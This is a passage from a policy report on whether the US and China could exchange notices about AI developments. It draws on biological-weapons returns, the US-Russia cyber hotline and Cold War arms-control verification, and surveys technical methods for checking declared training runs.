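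The value of the notice also depends on what B would do with it. If B would pause in return only when it was at least 80% sure, the notice alone would not change its decision, but the notice and the better search together would. Patell and Guest make a similar point about preventive war, that a rival unsure of American intentions may need only enough reassurance to keep it from attacking.

### The case for sending uncheckable notices

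A notice that a rival cannot check can still offer an innocent explanation for something the rival has partly seen. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew its newly released model from the public in response. A Chinese official who knew only that the model had vanished might have suspected that the American military had taken it over. The reason became public, but if it had not, a short notice could have explained the withdrawal with almost no effort.

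Such an explanation is most useful when it is likely to be true and the receiver has not thought of it. It is much less useful in a crisis, when the receiver already suspects an attack and expects the attacker to lie.

A notice also creates a record that later evidence may contradict. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. Many AI notices fall somewhere between them, because a leak, a defector or a later release might expose a lie that was undetectable at the time. But the notice has to be specific enough for evidence to contradict it. If a government wrote that on 1 December none of its developers had a model that could break into a power grid unaided, a test report from November could prove it wrong. If it promised to keep humans involved in "major" military operations, it could always reply that a particular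 operation was not major.

Preparing a notice can force a government to find out what its own companies are doing. To tell Beijing that no American developer had had a model stolen, Washington would first have to ask the developers. It might learn something important to its own security, whether or not Beijing believed the notice. *Strategic Insights* supports rules requiring transparency, even if only to government officials, and government AI offices with technical staff.

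The benefit depends on such rules. If companies could choose what to disclose, officials who would have to tell a rival about a theft might prefer not to hear about it.

Regular notices can also build working contacts. In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) show that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when one side knows more than the other. Patell and Guest add that continuing diplomacy gives a rival some evidence of whether a government's aims are changing, which matters because leaders and their goals change.

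MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from the two governments to meet often and share their methods for testing models, without bargaining over concessions. They blame the failure of the May 2024 meeting in Geneva partly on who attended. The United States sent technical experts, but China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. Such meetings are therefore unlikely to help much unless both sides send people who can discuss the technology.

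Finally, a government may be willing to offer only a notice that rivals cannot check. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control treaties often fail because a state cannot prove its compliance without revealing information that matters for its security. A notice without inspection avoids revealing that information but does not prove compliance. This is a good argument for starting with such notices when the alternative is no notice at all. The argument is weaker where a check would reveal little, and *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that states could often reduce the exposure with minor efforts, such as training models and running military AI in separate data centres.

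### The case against

Critics can object that uncheckable notices give false comfort. A careful government would take almost no comfort from a notice that raised its belief by one percentage point, but officials are not always careful. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to question one another's statements less than game theory suggests they should. A minister who is eager to avoid a race may treat 51% as if it were 90%.

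In the example above, if B paused every time A announced a pause, it would pause alone in 90 of 185 cases. The objection is therefore serious when the receiver might make a large sacrifice or do something hard to reverse, such as stopping its own training or cutting its intelligence budget. It is much weaker when the response takes little effort and is useful anyway, such as fixing a software weakness.

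A government could also use notices to deceive. Yoder argues that a rising state with hostile aims has a strong incentive to behave cooperatively while others can still stop it. A government that expected to gain a decisive lead in AI would have a similar incentive. It could send true notices for years on matters it cared little about, then use the trust it had earned to tell one important lie. A good record on minor incidents is therefore only weak evidence that a government is telling the truth when it says its country's most powerful model is switched off. Deception is less of a concern when a lie would gain the sender little, as when a government reports that criminals have stolen a model.

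The other danger is that an honest notice reveals a lead and speeds up the race. In the formal model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), states that discover they are far apart in capabilities compete less, while those that discover they are close may compete harder and take more risks with safety.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* adds a second condition. In its model, a state that is behind holds back a risky technology until it has caught up if it is either only moderately hostile to the leader or not very capable. This suggests that revealing a lead is most dangerous between bitter rivals of similar ability, which is roughly how many American and Chinese officials see each other.

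The Mythos announcement is a real case of a developer revealing a lead, and its effects were not all bad. MacCarthy and Schonander call it the turning point in the movement to restart the two governments' talks on AI risks. We can't tell from one case whether the announcement also made Chinese developers work faster.

The risk also depends on what the notice reveals. A government could warn a rival that a new model can find flaws in a common type of software, while keeping the training method secret. A notice about a better algorithm would be harder to make harmless, because just knowing that one exists would encourage the rival to look for it.

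## How have uncheckable declarations fared in other fields?

Governments have exchanged information about biological research since 1987, and the United States and Russia agreed to do the same for cyber incidents in 2013. Outsiders can see little of either, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and hackers need only a room with computers. Both cases show how unchecked statements have worked between rivals who had reasons to lie.

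### The yearly returns on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. It has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to send each other a yearly return about their biological activities, to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", and in 1991 they added more forms. The commitment is political, so a state that files nothing breaks no law. The six forms now in use ask about:

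- laboratories with the highest level of containment, and programmes to defend against biological weapons;
- unusual outbreaks of disease;
- the publication of research;
- relevant national laws;
- past biological weapons programmes, and past defensive ones;
- factories that make vaccines for people.

Outsiders can check some of this, because doctors and journalists may report an outbreak and a vaccine factory sells its products. But the purpose of a closed military laboratory is about as hard for them to determine as the purpose of a training run.

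*The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (United Nations, 2025) records the latest figures, given in August 2025 by the head of the UN unit that handles the returns. The unit received 113 returns in 2024, a record, from about three-fifths of the convention's members. By mid-August 2025 it had received 102, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier. Thirty-five states had never filed, down from 62 in 2020.

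Because so many states file no return, a missing one is weak evidence about any of them. The U.S. State Department (2025), which believes that North Korea has a biological weapons programme, reports that the country sent a return in 1990 that declared nothing and has sent none since. But dozens of other governments also fail to file, often because they lack the staff or expertise.

### What the Soviet Union left out

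The Soviet Union filed returns from the first year, while it was running a vast biological weapons programme. The programme dated from 1928 and combined work on vaccines with work on weapons, according to an outline history from the University of Maryland (2019). Moscow did not disclose the weapons in any of its returns. Until 1991 the forms had no question about past weapons programmes, so Moscow could leave out the most important fact without answering a direct question falsely.

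The returns did not expose the programme. In January 1984, three years before the first return, the United States had accused Moscow of violating the convention. Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain. In April 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed that the programme had existed, and he banned further work. The Russian newspaper Izvestiya concluded from this that "we were deceived", according to a headline listed in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*.

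This is strong evidence that a declaration does not restrain a government determined to cheat. Moscow was already breaking a binding treaty, so a voluntary form was unlikely to stop it. The case is much weaker evidence about governments with nothing to hide, or about subjects where lying would gain them little.

The dispute continued after Yeltsin's admission. The State Department says that Russia's later returns have been "incomplete and misleading", that Russia has not shown that it shut down key parts of the Soviet programme, and that it still has a weapons programme. Russia rejects such accusations, and its foreign ministry dismissed the American report for 2021 as "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

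The American complaint about China shows how a return can be useful even when nobody can verify it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry says that China has filed every year since 1989, and the State Department agrees. But the State Department says the returns have never mentioned two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, where it believes China once produced biological weapons. Any member of the convention can check whether the returns list these sites. Members can't learn from the returns what happened there, but the omission gives them a specific question to ask. The United States needed other information to know which sites to look for.

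### Who reads the returns?

Nobody can question a return without reading it. In late 2024 the UN unit surveyed about 60 officials who handle the convention in their own countries. Only 7% (about four people) said they regularly looked at other states' returns, and 59% said they hardly or never did. The sample was not representative, but these officials should be among the most likely readers. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also lists a lack of analysis among the system's weaknesses, along with low participation, doubts about accuracy and restricted access. In 2025 about 65% of the states that filed let only other governments see their returns, so independent researchers could not review those returns instead.

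The returns seem to have done more good inside the governments that prepare them. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) explains that collecting the information lets a government check that it knows about all the relevant work in its territory and brings together ministries that rarely discuss the subject. This supports the idea that writing a notice can be worthwhile even if the rival ignores it. But the UN unit found that many of the officials responsible have no legal power to demand information from others in their own country, so a return may be incomplete because a laboratory did not answer its own government.

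The exchange has also created a baseline of more than 2,300 returns since 1987 and a network of contacts. Since 2022 the unit has trained 1,888 people from 145 member states. The network may be shallow, since 42% of the officials surveyed had worked on the returns for only one or two years. The training relies largely on donations, and the head of the unit warned that recent progress could be reversed without them.

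### Asking a rival to explain

The convention has always required its members to consult one another about problems, but it has no inspectors who can settle disagreements. After Yeltsin's admission, Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its biological sites. The experts visited several civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but the three governments never agreed on visits to the military sites. Negotiations on a binding inspection system for all members collapsed in 2001.

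A right to ask questions can also be abused. The Trench's *The BTWC Confronting False Allegations And Disinformation* examines Russia's allegation, made after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, that the United States had sponsored illegal biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia used the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention's procedure to call a formal meeting that September. The United States and Ukraine answered that the laboratories protected public health, and the meeting ended without agreement.

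Since 2023 a working group of BWC members has been negotiating improvements. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would provide more training, accept partial returns as a temporary step, and review the forms every five years. It would also collect lessons from voluntary transparency measures, but its section on the returns has no procedure obliging a state to explain a gap. In the survey, 77% of the officials saw value in discussing returns collectively, but governments are more cautious. When the group discussed letting the UN unit compile factual information about the returns, Iran insisted that the unit not use open sources, which would have prevented the most obvious kind of check.

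Delegates provisionally agreed the section on the returns in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They can still withdraw their agreement if the group does not adopt the whole report at its final session, due to run from 7 to 11 December. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block the report.

### The cyber hotline

In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin announced three measures to stop a misunderstood cyber incident from turning into a crisis. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes them:

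1. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical details of malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory.
2. Either government could ask about a serious incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the offices that already exchanged missile-launch notices around the clock.
3. A secure telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

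These measures let the two sides ask questions and pass warnings without requiring either to declare its own hacking operations, so they demanded much less honesty than the biological returns. A joint working group met that November and planned regular meetings, but the United States suspended the group's parent commission after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The link between the risk reduction centers survived because the two governments still needed it to communicate about missiles.

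Washington first used the link for a cyber incident in 2016, when Russian hackers were interfering in the American presidential election. It sent the message on 31 October, eight days before the vote, according to CyberScoop. NBC Philadelphia reported that Washington said in the message that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace, and that it would hold Russia to that law.

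The Senate Intelligence Committee later counted eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, of which only three had any substance. The Americans followed their first message with technical information about the hacking. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the committee that Washington used the hotline partly because Russia often complained that American messages had not come through official channels. Russia could not make that complaint about these messages, but it still denied any connection to the hacking and said that it had been a victim of some of the same activity.

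It is unclear whether the message changed what Russia did. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress after the election that the activity "seemed to have curtailed". Rice believed American deterrence had some effect but could not be sure. But the committee found that Russian military hackers looked for weaknesses in county election websites as late as October. Days before the vote, and so probably after the hotline message, they sent more than 100 emails carrying malicious software to election officials and organisations in Florida.

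Russia may still have held back from something worse, such as altering votes, but the hotline would not be the only possible reason. Obama had warned Putin in person in September, and the US government had publicly accused Russia on 7 October. The committee counted at least five direct warnings in all, and American officials considered Obama's September warning the main one. The episode showed that the hotline could carry an accusation and technical evidence between two hostile governments, but nobody has shown that it changed Russian conduct.

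A message about criminals had a better result. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, a gang that extorted money from companies by locking their computers, and said it had acted on an American request. The two governments had set up separate talks on such gangs in 2021. Russia gained some goodwill from the arrests and gave up no operation of its own. The talks ended within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine.

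### Contact lists for many countries

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) grew out of the conference that produced the Stockholm Document, and both the United States and Russia belong to it. In November 2013, American and Russian officials discussed promoting cyber measures in the OSCE, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*. The OSCE adopted 11 voluntary measures the following month and added five in 2016. States agreed to share their cyber strategies, name contact points, exchange lists of the terms they use, and consult each other when an incident might cause tension.

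The United Nations opened a similar directory in May 2024, and more than 100 states have joined. Each can name a diplomat and a technical expert for other governments to contact in an emergency. The UN regularly sends test messages to check whether the contacts respond.

These tests address a real problem. American officials could not get through to Beijing after the embassy bombing in 1999. The tests can reveal a dead telephone number or an official who has changed jobs, but not whether the person who answers will know what happened or be allowed to tell the truth. Governments rarely publish such exchanges, so there is little record of real use, and neither list has yet been shown to have prevented a crisis. Neither can stop a state that attacks on purpose, and Russia belonged to the OSCE scheme throughout its cyberattacks on Ukraine.

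### What AI has in common with biology and hacking

| Feature | Biology | Cyber | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use | A laboratory can make vaccines or weapons | The same tool can test a network or attack it | The same model can find flaws to fix or to exploit |
| Small facilities | A laboratory fits in an ordinary building | Hackers need only computers | Research and testing are easy to hide, but the largest data centres are not |
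| Private actors | Drug companies and universities do much of the work | Companies run most networks, and criminals carry out many attacks | Companies build most frontier models |
| Quick change | New methods arrive faster than new forms | A secret flaw becomes useless once someone fixes it | Better training methods make thresholds obsolete |

The comparison is closest for AI events inside a company, such as a new algorithm or the discovery of a dangerous ability. It is too pessimistic for the construction of a large data centre, because a rival can photograph the building.

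A private developer might conceal an incident from its own government, a risk that the Soviet case does not illustrate. The biological returns suggest that naming an official as a contact point will not solve this problem unless that official can compel companies to answer.

The pace of change may be the biggest difficulty. States must file their biological returns by 15 April for the previous calendar year, so an event in early January can be more than 15 months old before other governments read about it. In 2026, Anthropic released a version of Mythos with safeguards about two months after announcing it. A yearly return could still give a useful baseline of who owns which data centres, but a warning about a new model or an escaped agent would need something like the hotline.

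The questions on the forms can also become outdated. Governments have made only minor changes to the biological forms since 1991. In August 2026 the chair of the working group cited reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature. The chair also warned that some of the group's decisions might have to wait until 2032 if the 2027 review conference could not carry them out immediately. An AI agreement updated this slowly could keep an outdated computing threshold for years.

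## Which agreed measures would make hidden AI events visible?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes made their weapons easier for the other side to watch. Arms control negotiators call such steps cooperative measures, because a state agrees to reveal what others could not otherwise see. Satellite images cannot show what a bomber is carrying, just as they cannot show what the chips in a data centre are calculating.

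### Bombers, tapes and a joint nuclear test

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to limit heavy bombers, but some aircraft built as bombers did other jobs. The SALT II treaty (*Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979) exempted such aircraft only if they had "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that they could not do a heavy bomber's work. Each side had to be able to verify these features with its own satellites. The Soviet Union promised to give such features to 31 Myasishchev bombers that it used as tankers.

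Under a looser rule, any external difference was enough for existing bombers that might carry long-range cruise missiles. The US Air Force added curved fairings to the wing roots of the B-52Gs that carried these missiles so that Soviet satellites could identify them. SALT II never entered into force, but both governments largely observed it for several years.

Warheads were harder to verify because nobody could count them inside a closed silo, so the treaty relied on a presumption. If a country had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher for that type counted towards the limit on such missiles, whatever was inside.

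The START treaty of 1991 required each side to share measurements from its missile tests. A missile radios these measurements, called telemetry, to its own engineers during flight. According to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the testing side had to hand over tapes of the telemetry within 50 days, with instructions for reading them. The other side could use the tapes to work out how much weight the missile could lift and how many warheads it had released. The treaty banned almost all encryption of telemetry. A warhead that stored measurements on board because hot gas blocked its radio had to broadcast some of them afterwards if it could. The other side could then compare its own recording of the broadcast with the tape.

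START also changed the launch notice by requiring the sender to state which radio frequencies the missile would use and whether it would encrypt any data (Russian Life, 2009). The receiver therefore knew which frequencies to monitor and when.

Mobile missiles were easier to hide than silos, so START confined them. The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists limits each home base for road-mobile launchers to five square kilometres and ten launchers, and allows the launchers to leave only for specified kinds of movement. On request, a country also had to open the roofs of some launcher garages and leave the launchers in view of satellites.

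The United States and the Soviet Union experimented with agreed measurements of nuclear tests. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it, because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. Foreign seismic stations could estimate its size only to within a factor of about 1.5. The United States favoured a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers bury a cable near the bomb, measure how fast the shock wave crushes and shortens it, and calculate the explosion's power from that speed. This required foreign technicians at the test site.

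In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried out their methods together. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), each set off a nuclear device at its own test site, in Nevada on 17 August and near Semipalatinsk in September, while specialists from both countries measured the results. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits this work with making ratification possible in 1990. The leader of the Soviet technical team thought meeting American physicists mattered more than developing the procedures.

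In all these cases, the two sides linked a hidden fact to something outsiders could see or measure. Some links were stronger than others. A dishonest air force could leave the fairings off a bomber and still load it with cruise missiles, but it could not use a tanker as a bomber if the tanker could not drop bombs. Likewise, a measure for AI is stronger if a government cannot fake it without giving up the activity it wants to hide.

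### Lists, visits and cameras

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods and sorts them into those that need no cooperation, those that need access to buildings, and those that need rules about chips. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, visits would count as oversight, re-running a developer's calculations as proof, and chip registers and monitoring devices as infrastructure.

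The simplest measure is a list of declared sites, with the address, power supply and number of chips for every data centre above an agreed size. The list would support notices about construction, but it would be most useful for exposing omissions. If the two governments agreed to run large groups of AI chips only at listed sites, running such a group in an unlisted hall would be a breach whatever the chips were doing, much as a missile launcher in the wrong place was suspicious under START. Negotiators could also borrow SALT II's presumption and count every large hall with suitable equipment as able to train a frontier model.

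A government could hide a site by leaving it off the list, and its rival would probably notice only if the site was large. The list also gives the sites' addresses to anyone who might want to attack them. Exchanging lists needs no new technology, so two governments could do it as soon as they agreed on what to include.

Visits would confirm a notice about chip deliveries or the size of a site. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare the chips' serial numbers with the declared inventory, look for tampering and read the chips' activity logs, if the chips keep them. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the serial numbers on a list of 50,000 were false, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false number. But the sample would not reveal a room of unlisted chips.

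Inspectors could also check the cables between racks. If these are too slow for thousands of chips to work in step, the hall can serve users but is badly suited to a large training run. This check comes closest to the converted Soviet tankers, because the slow cables limit what the hall can do. It may become less useful if developers learn to train across separate data centres with little loss of efficiency, since such training would work with slower cables. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that developers will learn to do this.

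A visitor would also see things such as the layout, the cooling system and the guards' routines. An operator could hide equipment, falsify the logs or borrow chips from another site for the day. Inspectors could counter the borrowing by visiting several sites at once or by using numbered seals like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which show whether anyone has opened a container. Visits need legal permission and trained people, but no new technology. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, and *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the agency already inspects nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese regulators.

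Sealed cameras at the loading doors would show when racks arrived or left between visits, which would confirm delivery dates and keep the last inventory useful for longer. They would also record the faces of staff and the kinds of equipment coming in. The operator might evade them by feeding the camera an old recording or bringing chips through another door. Nuclear inspectors have used cameras for decades, but door cameras would not show a developer switching a hall from serving users to training, because that doesn't require moving any equipment in or out.

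### Chips that report where they are

Under a chip register, each chip would receive a unique number at the factory, and its owner would report every sale and move. The register would confirm deliveries and reduce the number of chips that could be at a hidden site. An owner could cheat by declaring working chips broken and moving them, so inspectors would need proof that discarded chips had been destroyed. Older chips would be missing unless their owners added them. Two governments could start a basic register from existing company records, although this would reveal what each company had bought.

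Wasil and colleagues would also inspect chip factories. Inspectors could count the machines that print circuits to estimate the most chips a factory could make, then compare that estimate with the number of chips added to the register.

A location check tests whether a registered chip is roughly where its owner says. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

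This check could confirm that chips were in a particular region, but not which building they were in. An owner could defeat it by extracting the secret key and putting it in a device near the server. If the check worked, it would reveal the rough location of every chip, including those at sites too small for satellites to recognise.

Chips could report on their own work too. Wasil and colleagues cite graphics cards that Nvidia sold in 2021, which slowed down when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The precedent is discouraging, because Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and miners later found ways around it on others. A government trying to hide a military project would have far more resources than the miners.

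*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that features built into chips could offer the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but buyers may not trust the supplier. Beijing would have to believe that a reporting feature in an American chip could not also steal data or switch the chip off. The paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any action that would restrict a chip's use.

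### Watching the work itself

Shared power records would help confirm when a training run started, paused or stopped, because training has a recognisable pattern of power use. They would also show the most computing a site could have done, since each operation takes electricity. But they would show competitors how busy a company was and when its equipment had failed.

An operator could falsify the record, smooth out the pattern with batteries or run extra chips from an unmetered supply. A partial remedy would be to adapt a check from START, which let each side compare the missile tapes with broadcasts it had recorded. A rival could compare the power record with thermal satellite images taken on nights of its own choosing. The images would contradict the record if they showed a hot roof on a hall recorded as switched off. Meters are ordinary equipment, but nobody has yet published a test of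 the software that would recognise training at a large working site.

A network monitor would sit on the cables between chips and copy some of the data they exchange. Software would then check whether the traffic fitted the declared job. This could confirm that a notified training run was under way and that the connected chips were not also training something else. The monitor might miss work that stayed inside a single server or used a cable it did not cover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that engineers could add some versions to existing chips, while the most powerful versions would need redesigned hardware. Researchers still have to work out how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

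The traffic can include the model's weights and training data, so a monitor that sent it abroad would reveal the model. The analysis would therefore have to take place inside a sealed device or a computer that both sides trusted.

Re-running samples of the declared work would test a training notice most directly.

1. At regular intervals, the developer saves a copy of the unfinished model and sends its rival a fingerprint of the file. This is a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file.
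2. The rival picks one interval at random after the fingerprints have arrived.
3. A computer that both sides trust takes the copy from the start of the interval and repeats the training with the declared code and data.
4. The computer compares the result with the copy saved at the end.

The developer does not know which parts its rival will check, so it cannot prepare only those. But chips can round numbers slightly differently, so an honest developer's result may not match exactly, and a dishonest developer could try to keep the effects of its cheating within the permitted difference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists another unsolved problem, detecting code and data designed to fool the test. The method also does not cover chips that the developer did not declare.

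Other notifications concern facts that no meter can measure, such as the results of a safety test or the cause of an incident. IFP, an American think tank, described a possible solution in August 2026. A trusted AI system would read the developer's confidential records, answer a narrow question such as whether the developer had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. Both governments would have to trust the same AI system, and a developer could show it false records.

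Most of these methods track chips and computing, so better algorithms are harder for them to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that a lasting halt to AI development would have to cover algorithms and data as well, because progress in one can make up for limits on another. Notification would also have to cover them, since even perfect records of training runs would not reveal a better training method.

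### How soon could these measures work?

IFP found none of the technical methods mature and reported that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world were working on them. Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules about the computing done in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious work. Their plan would put special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and run confidential checks in a separate data centre that both sides have inspected.

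They are less confident about other subjects. On detecting and responding to AI emergencies, which is the closest match to an incident alert, they answer "no" today and "maybe" after five years. For rules about AI weapons, the prospects improve only from very limited to limited. The understanding on human control that Bessent reported from Shenzhen would therefore remain hard to check even if governments started work now.

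The estimate for data centres is encouraging because Harack and colleagues assumed difficult conditions, including rapid improvement in algorithms and military use of AI. But five years is a long time in AI, and no government has yet committed to an effort of that size.

Engineers also need to know what to build. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls on governments and companies to choose which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. For example, a tool that confirms that a company is using an agreed training method may not show that the model the company later deploys is the one it trained that way.

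IFP proposes something like the 1988 nuclear experiment. Teams, possibly including national AI institutes, would receive small clusters of chips and make mock agreements about how to use them. They could win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team had cheated. If Chinese and American teams took part, each could see how the other's instruments worked before relying on them. Shih and colleagues also call for research that both sides can trust. But the diplomats in 1988 already had a treaty with an agreed limit, while American and Chinese officials have not even published a definition of an AI incident.

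### When openness does harm

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that even measures that work may be unacceptable, because the evidence that proves compliance may also help a rival. The two sides can agree only if some level of openness satisfies the government doing the checking and is safe enough for the government being checked.

Suppose, with invented figures, that B wants a check that would catch cheating 80% of the time, and A will accept at most a 5% risk that the check leads to the theft of its best model. Visits with full access to the records would catch 80% of cheating but carry a 15% risk of theft, so A would refuse them. A sealed monitor that caught the same share with a 3% risk might be acceptable to both. Better instruments can therefore make an agreement possible even when the two governments trust each other no more than before.

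Model secrets are especially sensitive, because a thief who copies a finished model has nearly everything the developer paid for and can't be made to give it back. Sealed devices that report only "yes" or "no" reduce this danger, but B may suspect that a device built by A always answers "yes", and A may suspect that a device built by B contains a hidden transmitter. Each side would have to examine the design and pick devices at random to take apart. *If you can't trust, then verify*, which describes one draft design for data centres, argues that such a system has to be built from the bottom up to allow for the lack of trust.

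The missile treaties let countries keep some secrets by having them share only the measurements that mattered. START did not require them to provide the instructions for reading signals broadcast from a warhead, and New START barred any exchange of those signals, according to the protocol published by the US Department of Defense. A government might similarly disclose the number of operations in an AI training run but not the design of the model.

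The other danger is that a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets. This objection is fairly weak for the largest sites, since a rival with satellites already knows where most of them are. It is stronger for small sites, and for details such as which cooling pumps or electrical lines a hall cannot run without. Under START, the governments exchanged the coordinates and diagrams of missile sites but agreed not to publish them. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every year as part of an agreement not to attack them. The United States and China could make the same promise about the data centres they list, although they might not keep it in a war.

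Openness would also burden the United States and China unequally. American companies probably have more model secrets to lose, while China might be reluctant to show how few advanced chips it has. Identical rules would not remove this inequality, because each country would be giving up something different.

### Can laws at home reassure a rival abroad?

Governments can also make it riskier for companies to lie. The European Union's AI Act already requires a company to tell the European Commission within two weeks once it knows that a general-purpose model will take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The notice goes to a regulator, and the rule covers only models meant for the European market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include supplying misleading information.

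California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law counts developers as large only if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the penalty is small for them and a public court case might worry them more.

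Such laws help a foreign rival somewhat. A company that could face a penalty has more reason to tell its own government the truth, which makes an honest government's notices more accurate. The laws do little about a dishonest government, which could decline to prosecute a company that had lied at its request. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

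European law might help more, because neither Washington nor Beijing controls the European Commission. An American company that hid a large training run from Europe to please its own government would risk a European fine. But the filings are largely confidential, so Beijing could not simply read them. The law would also miss a secret military model, because it would never go on sale in Europe.

The United States would probably gain less from Chinese reporting laws than China would from American ones. *Local detours on a narrow path* warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce national law consistently. It describes competence and openness as more realistic goals than independence, and cites China's civilian nuclear regulators as an example. An American official would still want to see the regulator's evidence as well as its conclusion.

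### A training run, from bare statement to checkable package

If government A tells government B only that a company will start a large training run on 1 March, B can't check this because it doesn't know where to look or what counts as large.

A then adds that the company will use 50,000 H100s in a named hall to perform 10²⁶ operations and finish on 28 April. B can now calculate that the chips, at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, would need 58 days, which fits the dates. B can also use satellite pictures to check whether the hall has enough cooling. But the company could still train a different model there, or none. A could make the notice more convincing by attaching evidence to each part.

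| Statement | Evidence that A could attach | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chips in this hall | A visit to check 300 serial numbers, then cameras at the doors | There may be more chips in an unlisted room |
| Training from 1 March to 28 April | Power readings, which B compares with its own thermal images | The chips may be doing other work |
| 10²⁶ operations | Total electricity used | The chips may have worked faster or slower than stated |
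| The declared code and data | Fingerprints sent before the start, and random samples for re-running | The company may have faked a few short intervals |
| This is the finished model | A fingerprint of the final file | The company may change the model before releasing it |

The electricity figure is a useful cross-check. If each chip and its share of the server draw about 1,300 watts, the run needs 65 MW, or about 90,000 megawatt-hours over 58 days. If the meter recorded 130,000 megawatt-hours, the difference could power another 22,000 chips for the whole period, and A would have to explain it.

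The samples would show whether the chips had done the declared work. If the company saved a copy of the model every five minutes, B could pick one of the day's 288 intervals each evening, and the company could then delete most of the other copies. Repeating five minutes of work by 50,000 chips would take a shared cluster of 1,000 H100s a little over four hours, if it ran as efficiently. By the end of the run, B would have checked 58 intervals. B would have a 95% chance of finding at least one misreported interval if the company had misreported 5% of them, and a 44% chance if it had misreported 1%.

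A cluster of that size would need about 125 servers. IFP says a modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the cluster might cost tens of millions. Two governments could afford that, but they would also have to agree on where to put the cluster and who could enter the building.

A could provide much of this package today, including the address, the visit, the power readings and the fingerprints. Sending the fingerprints early would be worthwhile even without a shared cluster, because if the company later substituted different code or data, B would notice when it saw the files. The random samples would have to wait until both sides trusted the computers that re-ran them.

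The two governments would also need a procedure for missing or damaged evidence. Under START, a country that received a faulty telemetry tape had 45 days to complain, and the sender then had 30 days to explain the problem or supply a new copy. At that pace, this 58-day training run could end before B learned why a week of power readings was missing. An AI agreement would therefore need to require an answer within days.
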